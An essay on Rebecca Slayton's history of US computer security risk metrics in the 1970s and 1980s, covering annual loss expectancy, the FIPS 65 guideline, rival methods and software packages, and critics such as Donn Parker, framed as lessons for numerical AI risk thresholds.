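# Rebecca Slayton's history of computer security risk metrics and its lessons for numerical AI risk thresholds

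## What Slayton studied and what she concluded

Computer security risk analysis means listing what could go wrong with a computer system, then estimating how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do. It usually produces a risk metric, a number meant to express how much risk a system or organization faces. In the 1970s, United States government bodies began to require federal agencies to do such analyses, but the practitioners who had to secure the computers disputed the results. Their objections raise the question of what a security risk metric is good for if practitioners do not believe it.

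In *Measuring Risk* (2015), the historian Rebecca Slayton answered that question by studying the American debate of the 1970s and 1980s. She concluded that computer security risk management was valuable mainly for what organizations could learn while accounting for their risks, and less for the accuracy of the final measurement.

Slayton earned a doctorate in physical chemistry at Harvard, then turned to the history of technology and went on to teach science and technology studies at Cornell University. Her research examines how risk, governance and expertise relate, according to *Rebecca Slayton*, a profile by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC).

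The article appeared in the April–June 2015 issue of the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, a special issue on computer security. It came out of a July 2014 workshop where historians met with pioneers of the field. The Charles Babbage Institute, a center for computing history at the University of Minnesota, hosted the workshop with National Science Foundation funding (Yost, *Computer Security, Part 2*). In their introduction to *Computer Security* (2015), the guest editors wrote that historians had barely begun to study the subject, largely because they lacked archives and other sources. Slayton therefore had few other histories to check hers against.

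### Risk, metric and threshold

Suppose a family keeps a $600 bicycle in the shared hallway of its building. The risk is that somebody steals it. The neighbors recall about one theft every four years, so the family estimates its expected loss at $600 divided by four, or $150 a year. That figure is a risk metric. The family has also decided not to keep anything in the hallway if the expected loss is more than $100 a year. That limit is a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm beyond which the family judges an activity unacceptable. Because the bicycle is over the limit, the family can move it or buy a safeguard, which is any measure that makes a harmful event rarer or less damaging. A $40 lock that cuts thefts to one in twelve years reduces the expected loss to $50 a year.

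But the neighbors' memory is weak evidence. If the true rate is one theft in ten years, the expected loss without a lock is only $60, which is acceptable by the family's own standard. The threshold decision therefore depends on a theft rate that nobody knows reliably. Suppose that, while asking around, the family also learned that the street door does not latch. That is true whatever the theft rate is. If the family gets the door repaired, it has done on a small scale what Slayton calls organizational learning, because it has found one of its own weaknesses and acted on it.

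For several possible events, an analyst repeats the multiplication and adds the results. If event *i* happens *f*ᵢ times a year and does harm *h*ᵢ each time, the expected annual harm is *f*₁*h*₁ + *f*₂*h*₂ + … over all the events. Even when every estimate is right, the sum doesn't distinguish rare, severe harms from frequent, milder ones. A theft costing $600 once in four years and a fire costing $150,000 once in a thousand years both come to $150 a year, but few families would regard them as equally serious. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the product of probability and consequence an insufficient definition of risk because a risk-averse decision maker gives the extremes more weight than the average.

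Numerical risk thresholds are used in practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark for reactor core damage of less than one event in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, according to the online essay *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Some people now want similar limits for AI, though Slayton studied computer security.

### The regulators' number and the practitioners' doubts

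People wanted to measure computer security long before the dispute that Slayton studied. Charlene Deaver-Vazquez traces this wish to the 1960s in *Module 1* of a 2024 Boise State University textbook on cyber risk. In 1967 a Defense Science Board panel under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation noted that the level of security risk was hard to quantify and that this made policy decisions harder. In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, the federal standards body, held a workshop with the Association for Computing Machinery. One working group proposed a new engineering discipline for data security and named four things to quantify: risk, cost-effectiveness, "secure-worthiness" and the penetration of systems. Its members thought risk analysis was perhaps the most advanced of these. After the Privacy Act of 1974, the Bureau and the Office of Management and Budget issued guidelines for all agencies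 to analyze risk, but included little on how to do it.

Slayton attributes the regulators' enthusiasm to the association of risk analysis and measurement with objectivity, control and efficiency. Figures would also have appealed to administrators because two auditors who disagreed about an agency could still read the same figure. A central office could use figures to compare computer rooms its staff would never visit, and to direct money to the safeguards that prevented the most loss per dollar. Official interest lasted well into the next decade. In October 1985 the National Bureau of Standards (1985) published a 216-page study of methods for measuring the level of computer security.

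Robert Courtney, a computer engineer at IBM, also made a case for numbers. *Security risk assessment in electronic data processing systems* (Courtney, 1977) argued that an organization should bring its risk within tolerable limits at the lowest cost, using insurance as well as technical safeguards. To choose among safeguards by benefit and cost, the organization has to quantify the benefit. The 1972 working group drew on Courtney's work when it proposed what became annual loss expectancy, the estimated loss per event multiplied by the estimated events per year. So the division between regulators who wanted figures and practitioners who distrusted them was probably less clear than those two labels suggest.

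In Slayton's account, practitioners objected to the final measurement of risk, partly because they lacked data. The RAND researchers Rein Turn and Norman Shapiro developed formulas for security risk, but Deaver-Vazquez notes that these were of little use because nobody had the data to put into them. A formula for yearly loss requires a yearly frequency, and an organization that has never suffered, or never noticed, a particular kind of intrusion has no frequency to enter.

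Flater raised a deeper version of this doubt in slides for a 2016 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Bureau's successor. Five kilograms means five times a standard unit, but there is no unit of vulnerability, and in most cases it would be nonsense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another. Flater concluded that the task is really prediction, under unfavorable conditions. This argument from the science of measurement came three decades after the debate in Slayton's article. It does not show that practitioners in 1980 reasoned the same way, but it does suggest that their distrust had a sound basis. Researchers had still not settled the matter by then. SoS-VO's *Hard Problems*, a 2015 research list, included security metrics, and Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu wrote in *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) that the problem "stubbornly remains open".

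Slayton accepts that the early risk metrics did not measure risk accurately, but she denies that this made the exercise worthless. To account for its risks, an organization has to consider what assets it has, what could happen to those assets and what the loss would be. The people who do this could learn something about the organization even if the total they arrive at is wrong. She also concludes that organizations were "sorely tempted" to go through the motions of risk management and skip the learning, which was harder. A guideline that requires an analysis without explaining how to do one would seem to encourage this.

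Slayton later had a similar experience with figures of her own, which she described to the journalist John Markoff in *The Shadow of Cybersecurity Expertise*, an interview on the Human Centered podcast. She had tried to estimate what attackers and defenders each spent on Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States, Israel and others used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. She began almost as a joke, expecting to show how hard such costs are to standardize. She found that the attackers had probably spent a lot more than the defenders, contrary to the common belief that attack is cheaper. She also found that the attackers' apparent benefit, judged by the cost of the sanctions on Iran, was about ten times what the attack had cost them. She called the numbers "very, very fuzzy" and hoped nobody would take them too seriously, but she thought the exercise had taught her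 something. A scholar working out of curiosity is much less tempted to treat such an exercise as a formality than an agency working to a deadline.

### Where automation fits

The subtitle of Slayton's article includes automation alongside metrics and learning, and her August 2015 curriculum vitae lists a paper for the 2014 workshop whose title ends in "the Automation of Judgment". Deaver-Vazquez, loosely paraphrasing Slayton, links automation to learning by saying that automated methods appeal to people who want to avoid learning about their own vulnerabilities.

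Someone who analyzes a payroll system by hand has to find out which files matter, who can reach them and how the office would manage if they disappeared. A software package that comes with standard frequencies and losses spares the analyst most of those questions. This saves work for a manager who just wants the figure, but if the questions were the useful part, the package removes the benefit of the analysis and leaves the paperwork. Software can reduce learning when it supplies the judgments, but it need not do so when it only does the multiplication or prompts staff with questions they would not have thought to ask.

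The alternative in the same paraphrase is an order-of-magnitude method, which starts from the vulnerabilities an organization already has and rounds each estimate to the nearest power of ten. The method is simple enough for the organization's own staff to carry out, and people are unlikely to mistake an estimate like "about $10,000 a year" for a precise measurement.

In Deaver-Vazquez's textbook paraphrase, practitioners get value from learning, but in her abstract Slayton describes practitioners as disputing the value of risk analysis and presents the case for learning as her own. The difference affects how well supported her thesis is. Statements by practitioners at the time that they had learned from the exercise would be testimony in its favor, but if the idea is Slayton's, it is an interpretation of what they did and needs a different kind of evidence.

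### What would show that anyone learned

Slayton claims only that the process could contribute to organizational learning. A completed risk analysis does not show whether a given agency learned anything, because an agency that treated the analysis as a formality would produce the same document. Better evidence would be a weakness that nobody had on record before the analysis, followed by a new safeguard or a changed procedure. The dates would have to show that the analysis prompted the change, since a break-in or an audit could also have done so. Comparing agencies that analyzed their risks with similar agencies that did not would provide even stronger evidence.

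American regulators now look for part of this evidence. IAPP's *Risk analysis is the foundation of data security but regulator approaches differ* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Transportation Security Administration agree that a security program should address the problems a risk assessment identifies, and that the organization must update the assessment regularly. An investigator who applies this standard can check whether a finding led to a repair and then to a revised assessment. But a firm that wants to do the minimum could still list only the problems it already planned to fix.

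Individual testimony is easier to find. De Shon, a security engineer at Netflix, began there by breaking down and quantifying some of the highest-risk areas, and reported learning a lot from it. De Shon also valued the result because it could be used to argue to the company that particular security work was worth, say, $7 million a year. This is weak evidence because it is one engineer's recollection, and De Shon chose to do the exercise, while the agencies of the 1970s were instructed to. A required exercise may still be useful, however. Aaron Clark-Ginsberg, who worked with Slayton on a later project about regulation and infrastructure risk, argues in CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, a talk on cybersecurity standards for the electric grid, that imperfect regulations may still improve how complex industries manage their risks.

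There remains the possibility that an organization could learn as much with no numbers at all. The family with the bicycle did not need arithmetic to notice the latch. A checklist, a walk through the building or a hired intruder will also uncover weaknesses, and none of them leaves behind a doubtful figure for somebody to misuse. Some practitioners take this route: *Sidebar #4*, a blog post on risk, contains a worked example in which *Sidebar #4*'s author multiplies a 50% chance of an outage by its $5,000 cost to get $2,500 a year, then recalls having advised readers against the technique, partly because such formal analysis is rare in practice. (The answer is a yearly one only if the 50% is a chance per year, which the example does not specify.)

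Numbers make it possible to compare risks. The best case for them comes from nuclear power, where a 1975 government study known as WASH-1400 estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents. Critics contested its figures, but *Quantitative AI risk assessment* credits the study with finding that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk of an accident than the catastrophic failures on which regulators had concentrated. Four years later, minor events of this kind led to the accident at Three Mile Island. A checklist could have included all of these events without showing that together they contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures did.

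This example supports Slayton's thesis but also limits it. As she would expect, the analysts learned something important from figures that others disputed. But they learned a ranking, which depends on the relative sizes of the estimates. If the estimate for minor events had been a thousand times too high, they would have drawn the wrong lesson just as confidently. Analysts can discover an unlatched door without accurate estimates, but to decide whether to spend the year's budget on doors or on fire alarms, they need estimates that are accurate to perhaps a factor of ten. Security risks are also harder to rank than machinery risks, because intelligent adversaries choose where to attack. CISAC describes this source of uncertainty as irreducible in its account of Slayton's later work.

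Some specialists would answer that organizations need better estimation methods. Analytics' *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (2016) presents a book by Douglas Hubbard and a corporate cybersecurity expert as evidence that the most serious part of cybersecurity risk is probably the use of inferior methods to assess it. If that is right, organizations that settled for learning from risk assessment gave up too early on getting a reliable number. Flater's view of prediction implies instead that better methods will not make the number reliable, and that most of the value of the exercise is in what organizations learn from it, as Slayton concluded. The disagreement depends on how well past incidents predict what attackers will do next.

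## The 1979 federal guideline and its annual loss figure

In August 1979 the National Bureau of Standards gave federal agencies a step-by-step method for calculating annual loss expectancy (ALE), based on the work of Robert Courtney at IBM. The method appeared in the *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 65 (FIPS 65). A team could make two rough guesses about a computer application and look up the resulting yearly loss in a table.

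### From a workshop to a federal requirement

Courtney helped plan the December 1972 workshop on "controlled accessibility", which meant controlling who could access a computer system and its files. He sorted harm to data into six kinds: destruction, disclosure and modification, each either accidental or deliberate. The National Bureau of Standards published the workshop report in 1974. In it, Peter Browne, who chaired the measurements group, suggested this list as a starting point. Browne expected experience to produce actuarial tables like those insurers use, after which it would be "a simple step" to weigh costs against benefits.

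The group's conclusions were more cautious. One of its basic principles was that "There cannot be a single-figure metric for security". It also warned that samples would probably be extremely small, since a particular kind of threat might appear only once. The group did define risk as the probability of a threat multiplied by the exposure in dollars, but this is compatible with its principle because expected loss doesn't measure security. A computer center with little worth stealing could have a low expected loss and still be easy to break into.

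Browne also contributed to the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), or FIPS 31. Its principal author, Robert Jacobson of a private security firm, included a worked example of ALE for power failures. The example assigns a yearly probability and a loss to each length of delay: 0.75 and $3,000 for one hour, 0.31 and $21,000 for four hours, 0.10 and $67,000 for eight hours, and 0.09 and $260,000 for a day. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives $38,860 a year. An agency could get reasonable figures for power failures from its building engineer and the local utility.

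Fraud was much harder to estimate. The example has three programs that pay out money, and it assumes that someone would certainly notice a theft of 1% of the money and that an embezzler would tamper with at most one program change in ten. The expected loss comes to $155,000 a year. Jacobson and his coauthors conceded that this might look improbable, and suggested that further rounds of judgment might bring it down to $20,000, without any change at the agency itself.

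They still thought the attempt was worthwhile, because it led them to judge the smallest program as critical as the largest. The smallest paid out only a hundredth as much, but programmers expected to change it 25 times in the coming year, against five times for the largest, and every change was an opportunity for fraud. They admitted that the method was "not an exact science" but wrote that "disciplined thinking about risk" would be worth the effort. The government's own instructions therefore contained from the start a view close to the one Slayton reached four decades later.

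The Bureau then took up Courtney's own procedure, which used rougher estimates. With his permission, Susan Reed adapted it for federal agencies in an interim document, *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment* (1977). In July 1978 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made risk analysis compulsory in a memorandum to the heads of executive departments, *Security of Federal Automated Information Systems* (1978). FIPS 65 followed a year later to help agencies comply.

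According to the Boise State University textbook, federal guidelines gave little instruction on how to conduct an analysis. That criticism is too strong for FIPS 31 and FIPS 65, which both contain a procedure and worked examples. But agencies still lacked evidence of how often people would commit fraud, steal data or make costly mistakes.

### How a team reached its figure

An agency began by choosing a team. The Bureau wanted members from computer operations, systems programming, internal audit and physical security, along with the people responsible for each data file and the programs that used it. It advised against sending substitutes, and proposed that the team meet for only half of each day so that members would not rush to get back to their usual duties. An agency could hire a contractor, but the same staff still had to supply the information. If people learned from these analyses,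 much of what they learned probably came from auditors, programmers and security staff discussing the same files together.

The team then made separate lists of the replacement cost of the agency's assets, the threats its site faced, and the safeguards already in place. To help identify threats, the Bureau suggested asking whether an intruder could get at the trash, how close the computer was to cooking equipment, and whether management understood the problems of staff who worked shifts.

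Next the team went through the agency's applications one at a time. The Bureau reasoned that nobody could think of every harmful event, but that an agency had only a finite number of data files. This shortcut made sense for a single computer center. In the Federal Register (1996), OMB wrote that its 1978 memorandum had suited centralized computing with mostly custom-written software, and that systems had since become open and widely distributed. Listing every file would be much harder for such systems.

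For each application, the team estimated what it would cost if someone altered, destroyed or disclosed the data, or if the computer was unavailable for a given time. It also estimated how often each would happen. The team recorded all harm in dollars, including harm to people. Reed expected some readers to find this callous, and replied that courts also use money to redress physical and mental anguish.

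The Bureau told teams to ignore existing safeguards at this stage and to judge them later, when choosing protection. The ALE was therefore an estimate of what an agency would lose with no safeguards, which the agency's records could not show. If its protected files had never leaked, the team had to guess how often they would leak without the safeguards.

To save time, the team rounded both estimates to factors of ten. The Bureau saw no significant difference between a loss of $110,000 and one of $145,000, or between an event that happened twelve times a year and one that happened thirty times. Each rounded estimate had an index number from 1 to 8:

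| Index | Impact (*i*) | Frequency (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | Once in 300 years |
| 2 | $100 | Once in 30 years |
| 3 | $1,000 | Once in 3 years |
| 4 | $10,000 | Once in 100 days |
| 5 | $100,000 | Once in 10 days |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | Once a day |
| 7 | $10,000,000 | 10 times a day |
| 8 | $100,000,000 | 100 times a day |

An impact index of *i* means a loss of 10^*i* dollars. A frequency index of *f* means 10^(*f*−3)/3 events a year, so that an *f* of 3 is a third of an event a year, and each further step multiplies the frequency by ten. The product of impact and frequency is

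ALE = 10^*i* × 10^(*f*−3)/3 = 10^(*f*+*i*−3)/3.

For example, a $10,000 loss (*i* = 4) once every 10 days (*f* = 5) gives an expected loss of 10^6/3, or about $333,000 a year. The Bureau's table rounds this to $300,000, and a team could find it by looking along the row for *i* and down the column for *f*.

The 3 in the formula comes from treating 1,000 days as three years, which makes the result for daily events about 9% too low. Rounding to the nearest power of ten matters far more, because it can change an estimate by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). If rounding changes both estimates by that much in the same direction, the ALE is wrong by a factor of ten even if the team's original guesses were right.

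Finally, the team chose safeguards. It listed the threats in order of ALE and noted how much each safeguard would reduce the loss, what it would cost per year and how much the agency would save. The Bureau recommended considering procedures and physical barriers first, which it thought provided the most security for the money. In its example, one safeguard costs $10,000 and saves a net $24,000, while another costs $17,000 and saves a net $25,000. Teams could refine their estimates at this point, but probably not enough to make a 4% difference in savings meaningful.

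### How many people know?

The Bureau's advice on estimating the frequency of something that has never happened shows how much could depend on a guess. Its example is a payment system with good automated controls on the number of checks and the total amount. Between a hundred and a thousand people know they could change a recipient's address without detection, and any of them could have checks sent to an accomplice to cash.

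The Bureau considered once in 30 years much too rare and once in 10 days probably much too frequent, which left once in three years or once in 100 days. It advised the team to choose once in three years if one or two hundred people knew of the weakness, and once in 100 days if nearly a thousand knew or if management tolerated a certain amount of dishonesty.

The guideline does not include a loss for this case, so assume for illustration that each diversion costs $100,000 (*i* = 5). The ALE is then about $30,000 with *f* = 3 and about $300,000 with *f* = 4. Suppose also that a safeguard that would stop the diversions costs $100,000 a year. The agency should buy it if nearly a thousand people know the trick, but not if only two hundred do, and nobody keeps a record of how many employees know it.

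Even without settling on an exact ALE, a team would know that a clerk could redirect a check undetected, and it could look for a cheaper remedy, such as having a second person confirm each change of address. The exact figure matters only if every effective safeguard costs between $30,000 and $300,000 a year.

### Equal figures for unequal losses

The formula gives the same result, 10^6/3, for a $10 loss that happens 100 times a day (*i* = 1, *f* = 8) and a $100 million loss that happens once in 300 years (*i* = 8, *f* = 1), because the indices add up to nine in both cases. The Bureau's table lists both as $300,000. The small loss might be a recurring billing error that the agency could budget for, while the large one could stop the agency from functioning.

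Kevin Soo Hoo, in *How Much Is Enough?*, criticized ALE for giving such different losses the same score, though he acknowledged that a single number was appealingly simple. The Bureau's worksheet preserved the difference, because teams had to record *i* and *f* as well as the ALE. But the table for choosing safeguards listed only costs, savings and reductions in ALE, so a manager who looked only at that table would have missed the difference.

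The two figures also differ in how reliably an agency can estimate them. It could check its estimate of the $10 loss within a week by counting errors, but thirty years of perfect records might not be enough to tell whether the $100 million loss happens once in 300 years or once in 3,000.

Soo Hoo's remedy was decision analysis, which breaks a problem into the decisions to be made, the uncertainties that make them difficult and the preferences people use to value the outcomes. It treats risk as a list of possible outcomes and their likelihoods, and an agency that could not survive a $100 million loss can give that loss extra weight. Analysts use a probability distribution instead of a single guess for any quantity they are unsure of. They start with a simple model and add detail only where it could affect the decision.

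The check-diversion case shows what this adds. Suppose the team thinks there is a 70% chance that one or two hundred people know the trick and a 30% chance that nearly a thousand do. The expected loss is 0.7 × $30,000 + 0.3 × $300,000, or $111,000 a year, so the agency should buy the $100,000 safeguard. But if it could first find out how many people know, it would buy the safeguard only if nearly a thousand did. Its expected cost would then be 0.7 × $30,000 + 0.3 × $100,000, or $51,000. Finding out is therefore worth up to $49,000 in the first year, a reason to investigate further that a team would miss if it calculated only a single ALE.

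The 70% is still a guess, however, and better mathematics does not supply missing data. In his longer working paper of 2000, also called *How Much Is Enough?*, Soo Hoo compiled and criticized the public data on computer security. When he applied his model to such data, they justified only the cheapest additional safeguards. He called this conclusion "very weak", because the data were anecdotal and many experts thought they understated computer crime. His method did provide a way to state the uncertainty openly and see which guesses mattered.

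Soo Hoo expected insurance claims to produce the missing statistics eventually, and blamed the delay partly on organizations' reluctance to share their data. The Bureau told agencies to treat every worksheet and report from a risk analysis as highly sensitive. This was prudent, since a thief could use a list of weaknesses, but it would also have made it difficult for agencies to pool their experience into the actuarial tables that Browne had hoped for in 1972.

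### The files that were always on line

The Bureau demonstrated the method on an invented agency in central Kansas. One of the agency's systems, Application 870, held plans and budget information for the previous five years, the current year and the next five. Top managers could consult it from terminals in their offices, and the files were online throughout every working day.

According to Reed, the team asked whether anyone needed the files to be constantly available, since this made them far more vulnerable. Managers used the files infrequently, and constant access was more a convenience than a requirement. The agency could run the system on a schedule, or at 20 or 30 minutes' notice. The Bureau estimated that this would remove an exposure of several million dollars for only the cost of reviewing what the system had to do.

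The team could have found this weakness without a precise figure, and the decision hardly depended on one. Even if the team had overestimated the exposure a thousandfold, the true figure would still have been several thousand dollars, probably enough to cover much of the cost of the review. The figures were more useful for Application 100, a monthly report whose early release could affect the stock markets. The team found that possible losses at the 30 field offices were minor compared with those involving the master tape and the computer time needed to produce the report, so the agency knew where to concentrate its protection.

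The Bureau made up the agency, so these examples are evidence only of what it hoped teams would discover. They also fit poorly with its stated priorities, since the Bureau said the main aim of risk analysis was an economic balance between the impact of risks and the cost of protection, and called greater security awareness among staff a "secondary benefit". But the guideline also called the file-by-file review "very enlightening" and suggested that it could lead to simpler systems, as happened in the Application 870 example. Slayton reversed this order of importance, though learning in her sense requires more than awareness, so an agency whose staff all worried about Application 870 but left its files on line would have learned very little.

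OMB required agencies to do some kind of risk analysis, but the Bureau did not make its own method compulsory. It considered the technique still immature and feared that forcing every agency to use the same one would seriously impede its development. It planned instead to identify the elements any acceptable analysis must contain and put them in a standard. ALE never became a standard, but according to Soo Hoo, many of the people who built later risk models treated it as one.

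## Attempts to standardize and automate the estimates

In June 1980, ten months after the Bureau issued FIPS 65, *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Morse, 1980) compared five methods the US Navy could use to examine the security of its computer centers. Morse worked for the System Development Corporation (SDC), a contractor that had written one of the five for the Navy the year before. The others were FIPS 65, a provisional Air Force method, a Department of Agriculture handbook and a checklist by Peter Browne, who had chaired the measurements group at the 1972 workshop. All except the checklist produced an ALE.

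Morse judged the methods on the soundness of their theory, the labor they required, the clarity of their instructions, the reliability of their figures and their suitability for the Navy. He called the FIPS 65 approach "eminently reasonable" but thought it required too many guesses. For each pairing of a threat with an asset, a team has to estimate the frequency and impact of destruction, modification, disclosure and loss of service, which makes eight estimates. If 20 threats can each affect 30 assets, there are 600 pairings and 4,800 estimates. The Air Force method needs only 70 for the same site, because it uses one frequency and one percentage of damage per threat and one value per asset. But with a single value per asset, an analyst can't distinguish the cost of losing a file from the cost of a stranger reading it.

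The Air Force method was still slow. Its instructions allowed 60 days for a first analysis, and Morse estimated the work at 4 to 6 person-months, most of it by skilled staff. A knowledgeable person could read Browne's checklist of 954 questions in three days and apply it to a computer center in about a week. If that person had enough authority, the center could correct its weaknesses almost immediately. Morse thought it would be interesting to see a risk analysis justify its own cost, and suspected that informal methods like the checklist might be more cost-effective. But he didn't think a checklist could replace risk analysis, because it gave managers no figure to justify a larger budget.

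Morse ranked his own company's method first. He praised it for needing little time or expertise, but gave no estimate in person-months and admitted that one step was "lengthy and tedious". He also expected it to be more consistent than FIPS 65, reasoning that two equally expert teams analyzing the same site would get closer results if the instructions left less to their judgment. This is plausible, but SDC did not test it by having two teams analyze the same site.

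### The Air Force's 10% limit

The Air Force method included an early risk threshold. After calculating the ALE, the security officer divided it by the total value of the facility's assets. The Air Force accepted a result of 10% or less, and a facility below 10% did not have to consider more safeguards. Morse thought this limit could save a lot of unnecessary work, but noted that the Air Force did not justify the figure.

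Under this rule, a facility with $20 million in assets could expect to lose $1.9 million a year and still not consider a $50,000 safeguard that would save it $500,000. The result also depended on what the officer counted as an asset. If asset *a* is worth *v*ₐ and the facility expects to lose a fraction *L*ₐ of it each year, the percentage for the whole facility is

(*v*₁*L*₁ + *v*₂*L*₂ + …) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …).

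A facility's expected loss as a fraction of its value is the average of the fractions for its assets, weighted by their value. Suppose the computers are worth $4 million and have an expected yearly loss of 15%, while the building is worth $6 million and has an expected yearly loss of 2%. The computers alone are over the 10% limit. With the building included, the expected loss is $720,000 on $10 million, or 7.2%, so the facility passes even though the computers are no safer. Morse pointed out that choosing safeguards was so tedious that staff had a strong incentive to stay under 10%.

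### What forms and tables replace

SDC designed its method for Navy staff with no training in computer security. The user estimates the frequency of each threat on a printed list, following the instructions provided, and then rates each vulnerability (a path by which a threat could reach an asset) on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". One lookup table converts the threat's frequency and the vulnerability's rating into a frequency of successful attacks, and another combines that frequency with the asset's value to give an ALE.

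Two clerks who use the same tables should get similar figures, which would let the Navy compare its sites. But both figures could still be wrong. SDC's method assumed that every successful attack cost the full value of the asset, which Morse conceded was probably too pessimistic, and every clerk who followed the instructions would make the same assumption.

A clerk using the tables also skips many of the questions from which a FIPS 65 team could learn about its agency. But SDC left some judgment to users, who had to justify their ratings and work out which assets each combination of threat and vulnerability could affect. Morse called this second task "potentially frustrating" because the company could offer only general advice on it. It was probably the most instructive part of the method, since users had to think about how their own site worked.

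In *Technology Assessment*, the Bureau's long study of measurement methods, Neugent, Gilligan and colleagues (1985) found little evidence on whether a novice with a detailed method could match an expert with a loose one. They wrote that two teams using the same method on the same system would often reach different findings, though they gave no data. They also knew of evaluators who had focused so much on complex tools that they neglected the evaluation itself. Their study was not an independent check on Morse, because Neugent and Gilligan also worked for SDC and the study borrowed much of his analysis.

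By 1985 the Air Force had shelved its method and was replacing it with questionnaires. The Department of Agriculture had also shelved its handbook and was referring its agencies to FIPS 65.

### Words in place of numbers

Lance Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University, wanted the results of a risk analysis to reflect the uncertainty of the guesses behind them. SECURATE, a model from the late 1970s, used verbal ratings and fuzzy logic, and Hoffman and a colleague, Neitzel, developed a similar method in 1980. The analyst divides a computer center into systems and subsystems and assigns weights to the larger parts. For each of the smallest parts, the analyst rates the severity of a loss and the likelihood of a fault in words such as "low" or "high", and records their confidence in each rating.

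Fuzzy logic allows something to belong partly to a category. A $50,000 loss might be "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and "high" to a degree of 0.3, so no exact sum separates a medium loss from a high one. The program combines the ratings and weights and reports the risk to each part and to the whole center, again in words. Hoffman and Neitzel thought numbers would give users unwarranted confidence in the results.

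Other evaluators had the same worry. The accounting firm Touche Ross found that people misunderstood even its simple numerical ratings, and planned to replace them with letters. But words can also mislead, since two managers may agree that a risk is "high" when one means once a year and the other means once in ten years. Hoffman and Neitzel's method also left out costs, so a manager could not use it to decide whether a safeguard was worth buying. Neugent and colleagues, who included Hoffman, reported in 1985 that nobody was actively working on the method.

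### What the software packages did

Several people who had shaped the earlier methods later produced software. Hoffman developed RiskCALC, which calculates an ALE from questionnaire answers, and Browne developed RiskPAC, which scores each category of questions separately. Robert Jacobson, the principal author of FIPS 31, wrote IST/RAMP in 1976 and was still selling it fifteen years later.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Computer Security Center ran a laboratory that examined such packages. NIST's *Description of Automated Risk Management Packages* (1991) lists 23 of them. Their scores were not comparable, since the worst possible score was 28 in a package called Janber but 9 in one called MINIRISK. Scoring could also discourage honesty, and Browne's checklist included a warning that managers might withhold information or mislead the evaluators,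 especially if a low score would hurt them.

IST/RAMP was one such package. The user enters the rooms and their contents, the main data files, the applications, and the cost of delays. The package includes a database of threats, which the user can change. It calculates an ALE for each threat and asset, adjusting the loss per event to the type of harm. The loss from a fire depends on how much of a room it would damage, while the loss from a delay depends on how long delays usually last and when the system would have been idle anyway. For example, if a fire happens once in 20 years and destroys a tenth of a room worth $1 million, the expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000, or $5,000 a year.

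A sample report from March 1979 puts the expected physical damage to one computer center at $191,438 a year. Part of it reads:

| Threat | Expected damage per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fire in the computer room | $125,000 | 65.3% |
| Plumbing flood or roof leak | $41,356 | 21.6% |
| Gas explosion in the building | $10,858 | 5.7% |
| Fire that burns out the computer room | $6,244 | 3.3% |
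| Fire that burns out the building | $162 | 0.1% |

In this table, minor fires account for twenty times as much expected damage as a fire that guts the computer room. A manager could use this kind of ranking, which also made the WASH-1400 reactor study useful, but it depends on the frequencies in the database. If minor fires were ten times rarer, their expected damage would be $12,500 a year, and the manager should worry about the plumbing first. An analyst could test that change much more easily in IST/RAMP than on a paper worksheet, and see which guesses mattered.

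Nobody could predict the yearly damage from a building fire to the nearest dollar. Neugent and colleagues warned that the package produced figures even when some data were missing, and that such results "could look useful but be meaningless".

Slayton was concerned with what happened to learning when software took over the analysis. LAVA, a package from Los Alamos National Laboratory, could have promoted or prevented that learning, depending on how agencies used it. According to *LAVA/CIS Version 2.0* (1990), users did not need to know formal risk analysis because the software contained the expertise. But NIST's description also says that the approach called for a team with varied backgrounds to agree on each answer before entering it, and that reaching agreement might be the hardest part. A team that followed this advice would have had much the same discussions as a FIPS 65 team, but an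 agency in a hurry could have skipped them by having one employee fill in the answers alone.

### Parker and the defenders of numbers

Donn Parker, who had studied computer crime for decades at the research institute SRI International, thought that organizations should give up risk-based security. In a 2006 article quoted in *Risk-Based Security is the Emperor's New Clothes* (TaoSecurity, 2006), he asked whether managers gave security so little support because specialists presented it as a matter of risk. Managers take risks every day, he argued, so they find it easy to take one more. In a 2007 article quoted in *Donn Parker's “Risks of Risk-Based Security” Summarized* (Chuvakin, 2009), he wrote that justifying security by risk reduction made it "too easy to accept security vulnerabilities in exchange for other benefits". He added that it was easier to get money to stop virus attacks because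 they were already happening.

Parker also argued that there was too little valid data to estimate the risk to a particular organization, because victims kept their losses confidential. Even with better data, an analyst would have to predict how the organization, its enemies and their methods would change. Nobody had published proof that risk analysis worked.

Parker was right that no one had proved risk analysis works. Two decades earlier, Neugent and colleagues had found little evidence that it succeeded or failed. They suggested this was because organizations kept their findings secret and perhaps did not use the methods seriously, and because the methods included no way to check whether they had succeeded. But this lack of evidence does not show that risk analysis fails, and critics need evidence for their alternatives too.

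Adam Shostack, a specialist in finding design weaknesses in software, takes a position similar to Parker's. SC World reports that Shostack told practitioners to "stop doing risk" and rely on norms and standardized answers, because nobody can predict single incidents. Shostack would set priorities partly by the cost and impact of each repair. But the impact of a repair depends on how much harm the weakness would otherwise cause, so some estimate of risk is hard to avoid.

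The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?* (2008) that businesses cannot avoid managing risk, and can only choose whether to use data or to rely on "emotions, hunches and anecdotes". He agreed with Parker that security specialists often lack the data to manage risk well.

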